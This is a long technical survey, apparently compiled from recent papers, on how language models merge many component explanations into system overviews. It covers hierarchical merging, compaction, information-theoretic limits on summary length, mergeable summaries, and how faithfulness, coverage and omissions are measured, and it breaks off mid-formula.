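# Language models as summarizers of whole systems: how faithfully many component explanations become one overview

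## How language models turn many component reports into one overview

Most large systems are too big for one person to describe, so people describe them in pieces. Engineers document software module by module, and auditors write up one finding at a time. A component explanation is a text that covers one part of a system, and a system overview is a text built from component explanations and meant to describe the whole. Language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text to read and write text, can now produce overviews from more material than any person would read, but it is less clear how faithfully they reflect that material.

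The US Department of Defense has a large collection of such reports. Its auditors record deficiencies in notices, each with one or more findings and recommendations. They issued or reissued 2,473 notices in fiscal year 2025, according to *DOD Financial Management*, Khan's (2026) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) counts slightly more, with 1,038 about information technology and 1,447 about finance. At a higher level are 26 department-wide "material weaknesses", deficiencies or combinations of deficiencies serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected. In a sense, these 26 entries are already an overview, but checking whether they represent the notices faithfully would mean reading some 2,500 documents. In March 2026 the Secretary of Defense told a new audit task force to make maximum use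 of artificial intelligence. Khan lists matching transactions and answering auditors' requests for documents as uses. Summarizing the notices is not on the list, but it is an obvious candidate.

Research on the insides of AI models has produced collections of explanations too large for anyone to read in full. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron (a small unit of computation in a network) in GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged that these explanations were imperfect. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and larger model.

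What a language model can do with such a collection depends first on its context window, which *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) defines as the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the testing firm Artificial Analysis of the model that topped its ranking in November 2026, lists a window of one million tokens. If Pentagon notices averaged 1,000 tokens (an assumed figure), those from 2025 would total about 2.5 million, too many for the model to process together.

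### Four ways to build the overview

The simplest method is to put every component explanation into the model's context window and ask for an overview in a single pass. The model has all the original wording and can compare any two explanations directly, so anything missing from the overview was lost when the model wrote it. But the model may not use the text well even if it all fits in the window. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments from 2021 and 2023 in which models neglected distant parts of long inputs and did worse as the inputs grew. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may not have the same problems with inputs of the same length.

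When the material does not fit in the model's context window, or takes too much computation to process whole, the usual approach is recursive summarization, in which the model summarizes pieces of text, then summarizes the summaries until one remains. The tree-shaped form is called hierarchical merging. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A program cuts the input into fixed-length chunks, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins neighboring summaries up to a length limit, the model summarizes the result, and the cycle repeats until one text is left.

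Applying this to the Pentagon notices in groups of 50 would give 50 first-level summaries and then one overview. The model would have the full text of only 50 of the 2,473 notices while writing each first-level summary, and only the 50 summaries while writing the overview. It could connect related notices from different groups only in the overview, and only if the first-level summaries had kept the relevant details of each. It also couldn't check those summaries against the original notices at that stage, which is one reason why, as Ou and Lapata put it, merging can amplify invented claims.

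Incremental updating summarizes the notices in a chain. The model summarizes the first notice, then revises that summary as it reads each later one. At step 900 it has only notice 900 and the running summary, not the text of the first 899 notices. The model can interpret each new notice in light of what came before, which it can't do across the separate branches of a tree. But it has to decide what to keep from an early notice before reading the later one that would show why it matters, and it may drop something at each revision.

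AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, rely on a similar method called compaction. A short summary replaces the agent's long working history so that the agent can continue. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* valued the larger context window because it removed the need to compact repeatedly during an incident investigation.

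Retrieval works differently, because it leaves most of the text unread. A program cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages, and gives those few to the model. The model receives their exact wording, which is an advantage over any summary, but it receives nothing else. That may be enough to answer "which notices concern missing inventory records?", but it is a poor fit for "what is wrong with the department's accounts?", since no single notice resembles that question and the answer lies in the pattern across all of them. Edge and colleagues warn that users may end up with "samples of retrieved facts falsely presented as global summaries". Retrieval also makes unknown problems hard to find, because a passage has to resemble a question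 somebody thought to ask.

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these approaches on the same documents. Each of the 102 test cases held 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of financial reports or academic papers, and the benchmark's designers made sure that every document mattered to the answer. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers from 0 to 100. On average, a single pass over all the documents scored 68.0 and ordinary retrieval scored 33.0. A system that assigned one agent to each document and then merged their findings scored 58.1, at 38 percent of the single pass's cost.

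The low score for retrieval is the most informative result for system overviews, where every component also matters. The ten-point gap between the single pass and the merging system is harder to interpret, because the document agents ran on a cheaper model than the single pass did and searched their documents for passages instead of reading them through. All the findings also fit into one context window, so the system merged them in a single round, and the test did not cover merging over several rounds.

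### Hallucinations, omissions and lost qualifiers

Whichever way a builder chooses, the overview can depart from its sources in several ways, and a small invented case is enough to show them. Suppose that a water plant's document on its backup pump contains this passage:

> The backup pump starts by itself when pressure in the main pipe drops, provided the control unit has power. Its intake clogged twice last winter.

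And suppose that a model summarizes it as follows:

> The backup pump starts by itself when pressure drops, and inspectors have approved it.

The approval by inspectors is a hallucination, a claim in a summary that the source does not support. The clogged intake is an omission, information that belongs in the summary but is missing. The summary has also lost a qualifier, which is a condition, exception, scope limit or statement of uncertainty attached to a claim. The pump starts by itself only if the control unit has power, but the summary leaves out that condition and presents the automatic start as unconditional.

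Two measures follow from these definitions. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports, and coverage is the share of the source's important facts that appear in the summary. The lost qualifier makes both harder to score. A lenient checker would accept the first half of the summary because the source contains those words, and would score faithfulness at one claim out of two. A strict checker would reject it because the source gives a condition for the pump starting, and would score faithfulness at zero. Coverage depends on whether the checker counts the condition as a separate fact. If so, the summary includes one important fact out of three, and if not, one out of two. Published scores depend on choices like these, so they are less precise than they look.

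The missing condition also matters in practice. Suppose that, according to a second document, the control unit draws power from the same circuit as the main pump. If that circuit fails, the main pump stops, the pressure drops, and the backup pump does not start. This is an interaction hazard, a danger that arises from how components affect each other even though each works as described. Neither document mentions the hazard, but a reader who has both can work it out, and perhaps so can a model with both in its context window. But if a first-level summary has dropped the words about power, even a highly capable model at the top of the tree won't have the facts it needs to infer the hazard.

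### Where the method came from

Hierarchical merging with language models goes back largely to an OpenAI project that was mainly about scalable oversight, the problem of how people can train a model on a task they cannot easily check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used summarizing novels as their test case in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Hired readers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, so judging even one summary of a whole book was very expensive. The team therefore split the task into pieces small enough for a person to judge in minutes.

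The models came from the GPT-3 family and had a context window of 2,048 tokens. A program divided each book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each section in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized those summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and the results in batches of up to eight, until a single summary of at most 384 tokens remained, usually three levels above the section summaries. This compressed an average book by a factor of at least 300. Each step also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so the process was partly sequential. To train the model, labelers wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two that the model had written.

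The labelers judged each summary against its immediate input rather than the book. This made the work affordable, but it also meant that a labeler high in the tree would approve a summary that was faithful to its input even if that input was false. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that letting labelers consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of errors, but their models' context windows were too small and the change would have complicated the work.

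For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which could not have been in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15 percent a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received as well. On average, the model's summaries scored well below the human ones. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any of the individual steps, so judging only the steps would have overstated the quality of the overview. The researchers attributed this gap to errors accumulating from level to level.

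They acknowledge that the summaries often read like lists of events and frequently credited actions to the wrong character. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which had only that section to go on, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Every later step could have summarized its input faithfully and still repeated the mistake. Some errors came from outside the book, as when a summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. Where the program happened to cut the text also significantly affected the result.

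Wu and colleagues suspected that decomposition itself caused part of the trouble. A growing love or resentment may show only in small details spread over many chapters, each too minor for a chapter summary, so a major theme of the book never reaches the final summary. Writing each summary better would not obviously help, because leaving out a minor detail is the right decision for any single chapter. Hazards that arise from interactions between components can be lost in the same way.

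Today's largest context windows could hold a 120,000-token novel several times over, so a model can summarize one without a tree. Larger collections still need something like a tree, and the original reason for using one still applies. As Wu and colleagues pointed out, a person who has the whole tree can often trace a statement in the final summary to the passage it rests on. A source link points from the statement directly to that passage.

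Later systems grouped the pieces differently. In RAPTOR, Sarthi and colleagues cluster short passages by meaning instead of position in the text, summarize each cluster, and repeat the process on the summaries to build a tree. Related passages from distant chapters can therefore be summarized together early. A search then draws on every level of the tree, including the original passages. The researchers found minor hallucinations in about 4 percent of the summaries and saw none spread to the level above, which is more reassuring than Ou and Lapata's warning would suggest. *DTCRS* (2026), a newer tree-building method, still uses both RAPTOR and the 2021 book summarizer for comparison.

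Edge and colleagues at Microsoft built GraphRAG, which uses a language model to extract people, organizations and other entities from documents, and the relationships between them. An algorithm sorts the resulting network into nested groups, and the model summarizes each group. To answer a question, the system generates a partial answer from each summary and then combines the partial answers. On two collections of more than a million tokens each, a model acting as judge rated these answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary retrieval in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons. Edge and colleagues did not compare how often the two systems gave fabricated information.

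## What theory says repeated compression must lose

Suppose an organization wants a 1,000-token overview of 4,096 documents of 5,000 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in all. A model summarizes each document in 1,000 tokens, then repeatedly merges the summaries, eight at a time, into new 1,000-token summaries. This leaves 512 summaries, then 64, then 8, then one. The first summaries shorten the text by a factor of 5 and each of the four rounds of merging by a factor of 8, so the overall compression is about 20,000 to 1, which leaves about a quarter of a token per document in the overview.

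A detail from one document has to survive all five steps. If each step keeps it with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it reaches the overview with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Incremental updating is much more likely to lose a detail from the first document, which has to survive 4,095 revisions. Even if each revision keeps it with probability 0.999, its chance of reaching the end is under 2 percent.

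If the steps are not independent, the share of details that survives can be higher or lower than 0.59. If every step would drop the same unimportant-looking 10 percent, whatever survives the first step survives the rest, and the share is 0.9. But a document summary might drop remarks that look minor within the document, while a merge drops whatever concerns only one document. If each of the five steps drops a different 10 percent of the original details, only half survive. The share kept at each step can also fall along the way. Once a step has shortened "provided the control unit has power" to "normally", the next step is more likely to drop it.

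A per-step survival rate of 0.9 can't hold for every document. If one detail from each document had a 0.59 chance of surviving into the overview, the overview would have to fit about 2,400 details into 1,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per detail, it has room for 50, or one for about every 80 documents, which is an average survival rate of 0.41 per step. Only details that the model tends to keep, or that many documents share, can do much better.

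### Why later steps cannot restore what earlier steps lost

The general result here is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the answer to some question about the system, C the full set of component explanations, and M a summary of them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to the summaries that AI agents pass to each other:

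I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, which is how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The inequality means that nobody can learn more about the answer from a summary than from the text it summarizes. The same applies to a summary of summaries, so the available information about any question can only stay the same or shrink from one level to the next. It stays the same if each step drops only what is irrelevant to that question, so the inequality doesn't prove that an overview is bad. It does mean that a model at the top of the tree can't restore dropped facts about this particular system, although it can add general knowledge.

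The shrinkage applies only while each step works from the previous step's output. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) includes a proof that information can increase again once a later step has direct access to the original evidence. The proof supports including source links, provided that something in the summary prompts a reader to follow them.

*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler argument for the same limit. If two different histories have the same summary, nobody who has only the summary can tell them apart. Suppose the backup pump's control unit shares the main pump's circuit in one water plant and has its own supply in another. A model summarizes both plants as "The backup pump starts by itself when pressure drops." A later model with only this sentence must treat both plants alike when asked what happens if the main circuit fails, so it will be wrong about one of them.

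Chai and colleagues built an alternative to compaction that stores the model's internal record of older text and reloads the relevant parts. It raised the success rate on long software tasks from 43.8 to 48.4 percent. The gain is modest, perhaps because most tasks don't depend on the details that compaction drops.

The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone asks a question. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) treats compression with a known question and compression without one as separate problems, since different questions may need different information. Someone who builds a system overview to look for unknown hazards has the harder problem of compressing without a known question.

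### How long a summary has to be

A short text can take only so many forms, which limits how many situations it can distinguish. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit from the summary's length and the size of the model's vocabulary. For a 1,000-token overview and an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 16,600 bits, or four bits for each of the 4,096 documents. Even a perfect code could therefore record the answers to only four unrelated yes-or-no questions about each document, and ordinary prose would record far fewer because it is so redundant.

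In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) study how long a summary must be to answer a particular kind of question. In their model, one procedure condenses the history into a message of limited length, and another uses only that message to answer a question that arrives later. They prove that the shortest message that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the task's "one-way communication complexity". This is the length of the shortest message that someone with the data can send to someone with the question so that the second person can answer it at that error rate. Computer scientists have worked out this quantity for many kinds of questions, so their results carry over to compaction. For instance, if a summary must always show whether any of a project's software packages is on a later list of vulnerable ones, it needs about as much space as the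 full list of the project's packages.

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that rewriting can beat excerpting. Suppose there are 1,024 possible faults and the summary must record exactly which ones are present. A list with one yes-or-no mark per fault, in a fixed order, takes 1,024 bits. A method that can only copy the names of the faults needs up to 10,240 bits, because each name takes 10. Language models have this advantage over tools that only select passages, because they can rephrase and aggregate.

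They then tested a real system against the theoretical limit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize it. They explained in the instructions that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, the model answered 200 such questions, half of them about addresses that were not on the list. In three runs it got 51, 54 and 56 percent wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2 percent wrong.

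The theory lets us split this error into two parts. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address. By the formula that Tirmazi and colleagues use, no method could have got the error below about 26 percent at that length. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, would have erred on about a third of the questions. So roughly half the error was unavoidable given the length, and the rest came from how the model used the space. It described the list in general terms, mentioning phishing pages and Canadian hockey, which does almost nothing to identify individual addresses. The model also partly determined the length, and at about 85,000 bits the theoretical minimum error falls to 1 percent.

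A list of web addresses is unusually hard to summarize because few of its entries can be inferred from the others. Component explanations repeat each other and follow patterns, so they should compress better. A lower bound holds for every summarizer, but a proof that a good short summary exists doesn't show that a language model can write it or that another can read it. The proofs also assume that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary.

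### How losses add up over many steps

Tirmazi and colleagues analyze only a single compaction and leave repeated compaction as an open problem, though they point out that further rounds can only discard more. Jeong and colleagues have a partial answer for incremental updating. Let H be everything the model has read after t steps, z the running summary, and Y the facts that matter for the task. The information about Y that H contains and z lacks has two sources. One is what the latest update dropped from its own input, which consists of the previous summary and the new text. The other is what earlier updates had already dropped and the new text doesn't supply again. If no single update drops more than ε, then

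I(Y; H | z) ≤ t × ε

where the left side stands for the missing information. With 4,096 documents and a loss of 0.01 bits per update, the total is at most about 41 bits. This is a ceiling and not a forecast. The loss can even be zero if the summary has room for everything relevant and the model updates it perfectly. The proof also takes ε as given, and whether a real model keeps each loss below some small value is a separate, empirical matter.

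Jeong and colleagues prove that choosing the best summary at each step can produce a bad final summary. After the first document, the best summary may use all its space for that document's details. The model must then either leave out later material or overwrite earlier facts that it can't read again.

Their experiment is consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Flash read scientific papers in up to 25 chunks of 500 tokens, keeping a running summary of at most 500 tokens, and then answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary. Wrong answers lost points and abstentions did not. The model scored 31 percent with ordinary prompting, 29 percent after training on the best of eight candidate summaries at each step, and 66 percent after training to preserve whatever would matter later. On a separate test about material from early in the paper, it scored 17 percent with ordinary prompting and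 49 percent after training to preserve what would matter later. But ordinary prompting also reached 64 percent when the summary could be 2,000 tokens long, so extra space helped almost as much as better choices about what to keep. The compression was also far milder than in the tree above, at about 25 to 1 for the 500-token summary and 6 to 1 for the 2,000-token one.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary affects the next. This is consistent with the ceiling of t × ε, since ε has to cover the worst update, and the ceiling rises if early mistakes make later updates worse. The paper also predicts that error will stay roughly flat if the system keeps the original text and can look up what a summary dropped.

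Agents could avoid this build-up of losses by starting over from the originals for every question, but they rarely do because it is slow and expensive, as Tirmazi and colleagues show. At mid-2026 prices, having Claude Fable 5 condense an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes each time.

### Summaries that merge without extra loss

Some facts survive any number of merges. If each first-level summary records how many open findings its documents contain, adding those numbers gives the exact total, whatever the shape of the merge tree. *Mergeable Summaries* (Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, 2012) defines this property formally. A summarization method is mergeable if any two of its summaries, each with an error of at most ε, can be combined into a summary of all the data whose error is still at most ε. The combined summary must also be no longer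 than the method allows for one made directly from all the data. Sums, counts and maximums are mergeable, as are averages stored with their counts.

The median of a combined group can't be computed from the medians of its parts. The groups {1, 2, 9} and {3, 4, 5} have medians of 2 and 4, and the median of all six numbers is 3.5. If the first group is {2, 2, 2} instead, the two medians are still 2 and 4, but the median of all six is 2.5. No formula or language model given only the numbers 2 and 4 can get both cases right. Similarly, if one sentence describes two different water plants, nobody can tell the plants apart from that sentence.

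The remedy is to pass more than the median up the tree. Agarwal and colleagues designed a summary that can estimate any percentile, and its size depends on the permitted error but not on the amount of data. With a permitted error of 1 percent, its estimate of the median of a million numbers would, with high probability, rank between 490,000 and 510,000, even after many merges. In many earlier methods the error grew with each merge, and in one, combining two summaries could double it.

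Combining summaries in a tree requires more of them than adding to one summary in a chain. *Optimal quantile estimation* (2024) notes that every percentile summary of this type can absorb small additions one after another without extra error, but only some allow two large summaries to be merged freely.

A summary that meets its error guarantee may still omit what a safety reviewer wants. Agarwal and colleagues also study summaries of which items occur most often, where the permitted error is a share of the whole collection. If that share is 1 percent and the collection has 4,096 entries, the summary can leave out an item that occurs 40 times and still meet the guarantee. A hazard that only one document mentions is far below that threshold. *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability* (2026) covers a stricter standard, under which estimates become more precise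 toward one end of the ranking.

None of these proofs covers prose. A phrase such as "most components have been tested" behaves like a median, because two summaries that both contain it don't determine precisely what share of the whole system has been tested. But a builder can ask the model to fill in fields that can be merged, such as the number of components tested and the total number, and have an ordinary program add them.

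### When splitting beats a single pass

The choice of what each part passes upward is central to a theory by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* They consider a system in which worker models each process one chunk of a long text and a manager model merges the results. They take the system's score as a fraction of a perfect answer's score and write it as a product:

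overall fraction = task × aggregator × model

The task factor is the best score any merger could reach from ideal chunk results, as a fraction of a perfect score. It falls below 1 when the answer depends on connections between chunks that the results don't carry (cross-chunk dependence). The aggregator factor is the actual merger's score divided by the best possible merger's, when both have ideal chunk results. The model factor is the fraction of the actual merger's score that remains when the workers' actual results replace the ideal ones. It reflects errors that tend to grow with chunk length. The three factors multiply, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 would give 65 percent of a perfect score. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of three losses, which Xu and colleagues call task noise, aggregator noise and model noise.

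This equation is true by definition, because the intermediate scores cancel out. The prediction further assumes that a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, and that a split system's loss per chunk, including the loss from merging, stays below some constant. If both hold, splitting the text gives a better score beyond some length, even with weaker models. That score may still be poor. Because the losses are logarithms, a loss of 0.05 per chunk over 100 chunks would leave less than 1 percent of a perfect score.

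Xu and colleagues tested several models from 2024 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The scores below are out of 1 and are for Llama-3.1-70B on 128,000-token inputs.

| Task | Single pass | 64,000-token chunks | 16,000-token chunks | 1,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 0.15 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
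| Summarize a book | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Identify a masked character in dialogue | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Splitting the input helped greatly with lookup and with finding numbers. On the number task, it also raised Llama's score above the 0.33 that the stronger GPT-4o achieved in a single pass. A planning model rewrote the instructions for this task so that the workers' answers could be combined. For example, to find the second-smallest number overall, each worker returned its two smallest. Smaller chunks gave steadily worse results for identifying a character, which depends on relationships spread through the whole script. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens did not help. The gains on book summaries are hard to interpret because the score measures shared wording with a reference summary, not faithfulness.

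The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that a single model's performance collapses as the input gets longer. GPT-4o looked up values perfectly at every length tested, and Claude Opus 4.8's 2 percent error on a 500,000-token list suggests that the crossover for simple lookup now occurs at a much greater length. For harder tasks, it may still occur at shorter lengths.

Tran and Kiela argue from the data processing inequality that a single pass should never do worse than a split system, since a model with the full text could always write the same summary for itself and answer from that. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) objects that this assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that the model uses a long text as well as a short one. Tran and Kiela's own experiments partly support the objection, since the split system did better when they corrupted much of the text. *PACE* (2026)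 adds that the argument requires both systems to have the same budget for reasoning.

The 4,096 documents don't fit in a one-million-token window, but the builder can still choose the size of the groups. A model could read about 180 of the original documents at a time, producing 23 summaries to combine in one merge. Each detail would then be compressed twice instead of five times, and the model could compare each document directly with about 179 others. Larger groups would add model noise, but the amount is easy to test. Xu and colleagues found a chunk size that scored within 0.04 of the best by trying each size on just five documents. Larger groups would not change the length of the overview, which would still have a quarter of a token for each document.

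## How unsupported claims and omissions are measured

To score a summary's faithfulness, researchers usually split it into single claims and look for support for each one in the source. People can do this, but often a language model, called a "model judge", does it instead. For the earlier summary, "The backup pump starts by itself when pressure drops, and inspectors have approved it," the judge would separate the claim about starting from the claim about approval, replace "it" with "the backup pump" so that each claim makes sense alone, and check both against the pump's document. The score depends on how finely the judge splits the text. A lenient judge gives this summary one out of two, but if it also separates "starts by itself" from "when pressure drops", the same summary scores two out of three.

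The measured rate of unsupported claims also depends on what counts as support. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, may use general knowledge as well as the source. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) show in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that this choice can reverse a result. On one collection of science summaries, human writers scored below the average of five models when only the source counted. Their scores recovered once the checkers could consult outside knowledge, because the writers had added background to help the reader. For a system overview, the source-only rule seems safer, since a statement that is true of most backup pumps may be false of the pump in that system.

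To measure coverage, someone instead lists the source's important facts, and the judge checks which ones appear in the summary. The judge again needs a rule for near misses. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) instruct their judge to accept a vaguer statement only if it still conveys the essential content, so mentioning a budget without its amount would not count.

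Suppose a source has ten key facts. A summary of it contains eight claims, seven of which the source supports. Five of those seven each convey a different key fact, and the other two are about minor details.

faithfulness = 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5%

coverage = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

A reader who saw only the faithfulness score would think the summary was nearly right, when half of the key facts are missing. Faithfulness can also improve without making the summary more useful. Deleting the unsupported claim raises faithfulness to 100 percent but leaves coverage at 50 percent. Adding twelve true but trivial claims instead raises faithfulness to 95 percent. Cutting the summary down to one correct key fact gives 100 percent faithfulness and 10 percent coverage.

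Gaps at least this large occur in real summaries. Sood and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write meeting minutes. On academic meetings, of which there were only six, one version scored 92 percent on faithfulness but captured only 21 percent of the facts in the human-written minutes. On European Parliament debates, the same version scored about 41 percent on both measures.

Many benchmarks use a stricter rule that counts a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. Under this rule, the summary with seven supported claims out of eight fails. Long overviews will often fail. If each of 40 claims has a 98 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others, the whole overview has only a 45 percent chance of passing. A "hallucination rate" can therefore mean the share of claims that are unsupported or the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported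 claim, and the two figures can differ greatly.

### How reliable model judges are

To test their judge, an open model from 2024, Sood and colleagues had two people independently relabel 741 of its decisions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the two people was 0.79 to 0.84. Between the judge and the people, it was 0.71 to 0.76 on coverage, but only 0.57 to 0.63 on faithfulness and on whether a claim was important enough to include. In 87 to 94 percent of the cases where both people disagreed with the judge, it had accepted a fact that they rejected, so its scores are probably too high.

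Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared many automatic checkers on four collections of human-labeled summaries. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best checker, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4 percent. On FaithBench, a collection of articles chosen because checkers often disagreed about their summaries, the best result was 68.8 percent. Splitting summaries into claims lowered GPT-4o's average to 73.0 percent.

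The judge o3-mini did much better on FaithBench, at 84.0 percent, when it could read human annotations of nine other summaries of the same article. But nobody would have such annotations for a new system overview.

Liu and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both to write summaries and to judge them. They excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. Human raters ranked the human-written summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, and the model judges did so in 70 to 95 percent. Both groups also rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness. This is good evidence that current judges rank whole summaries much as people do, but weaker evidence about how well they check single claims, because a judge can get the ranking right and still miss many individual errors.

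In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor labeled summaries of 522 support cases. A GPT-4o judge matched the expert better than human annotators did on almost every measure, and was about 15 times faster. But the task was to answer three yes-or-no questions about one conversation, which is far easier than checking a claim against thousands of documents. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that LLM judges give inconsistent ratings when they rate the same material again, and that how well they can replace people varies greatly between datasets.

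Human labels of faithfulness can also be wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary when most of its sentences are right, even where the rules require all of them to be. They had five models judge each summary sentence separately in four widely used benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2 to 40 percent of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unfaithful.

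So some apparent errors by model judges are really errors by the annotators, and a judge can also gain agreement by being as lenient as they are. A balanced accuracy of 77 percent may therefore understate the accuracy of a strict judge or overstate that of a lenient one. Labels for single claims avoid much of this problem, but they take more work to collect, and Zhang and colleagues found some of the same leniency within single sentences.

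### Finding what is missing

A judge can check an unsupported claim by looking at the text, but identifying an omission requires deciding which missing facts matter. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to make a definitive list of the facts a text should contain, so they start from a given set of documents and have a model filter the facts for relevance. Their most detailed method then compares the facts in pairs. By their formula, checking an overview with 50 claims against 10,000 relevant facts would take about 101 million comparisons. A simpler method, which gives one model all the text and asks what is missing, worked surprisingly well in their tests, but it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret.

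A more basic problem is that coverage scores barely distinguish between short overviews of a large collection. If each of the 4,096 documents in the earlier example has ten key facts, there are 40,960 in all, and an overview with room for 50 covers about 0.1 percent of them. Coverage becomes informative only after someone decides which facts matter to the system as a whole, and working that out is much of the purpose of the overview.

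Hospital records partly show which facts belong in a summary, because clinicians have been making that decision in writing for decades. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses those decisions to separate salience (whether a fact belongs in the summary) from coverage (whether the summary contains it). The paper cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries in which the two problems were about equally common.

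Lin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 admissions to one medical center. Each label recorded whether the clinician's own summary reflected the sentence, and about 36 percent of the sentences were reflected. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these labels. For a new admission, this model ranks the sentences by salience, a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100, and the system flags those it doesn't cover as possible omissions. Checking one summary costs between $0.03 and $0.13.

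The usual score for such a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen salient sentence above a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. OmitEHR scored 0.828, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.806 when asked directly how likely a physician would be to include each sentence. That small lead may come from the labels, since the two did not differ significantly on 300 sentences that clinicians had labeled.

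OmitEHR had a clearer advantage in a blinded review. For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians examined the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and from a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience.

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini for salience |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The difference between the rows shows that "important" is partly a matter of opinion. The clinicians' agreement on OmitEHR's candidates had a kappa of only 0.43, and when they rejected a candidate, it was usually because they thought it unimportant. The review included no decoys, so it doesn't show how readily they confirmed false candidates. It also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because nobody read the full records to look for them. OmitEHR checks only its top 100 sentences, which contained about half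 of those labeled salient.

Builders of system overviews would struggle to copy this approach because most systems have no archive of thousands of expert-written overviews to learn from. Even with such an archive, a model trained on what past authors included would tend to assign low ranks to the kind of hazard they overlooked.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, leave salience aside and test only whether a summary covers a fact that someone has already chosen. They change that fact in the source, keep the summary fixed, and measure how much less probable the summary becomes to a language model:

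Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

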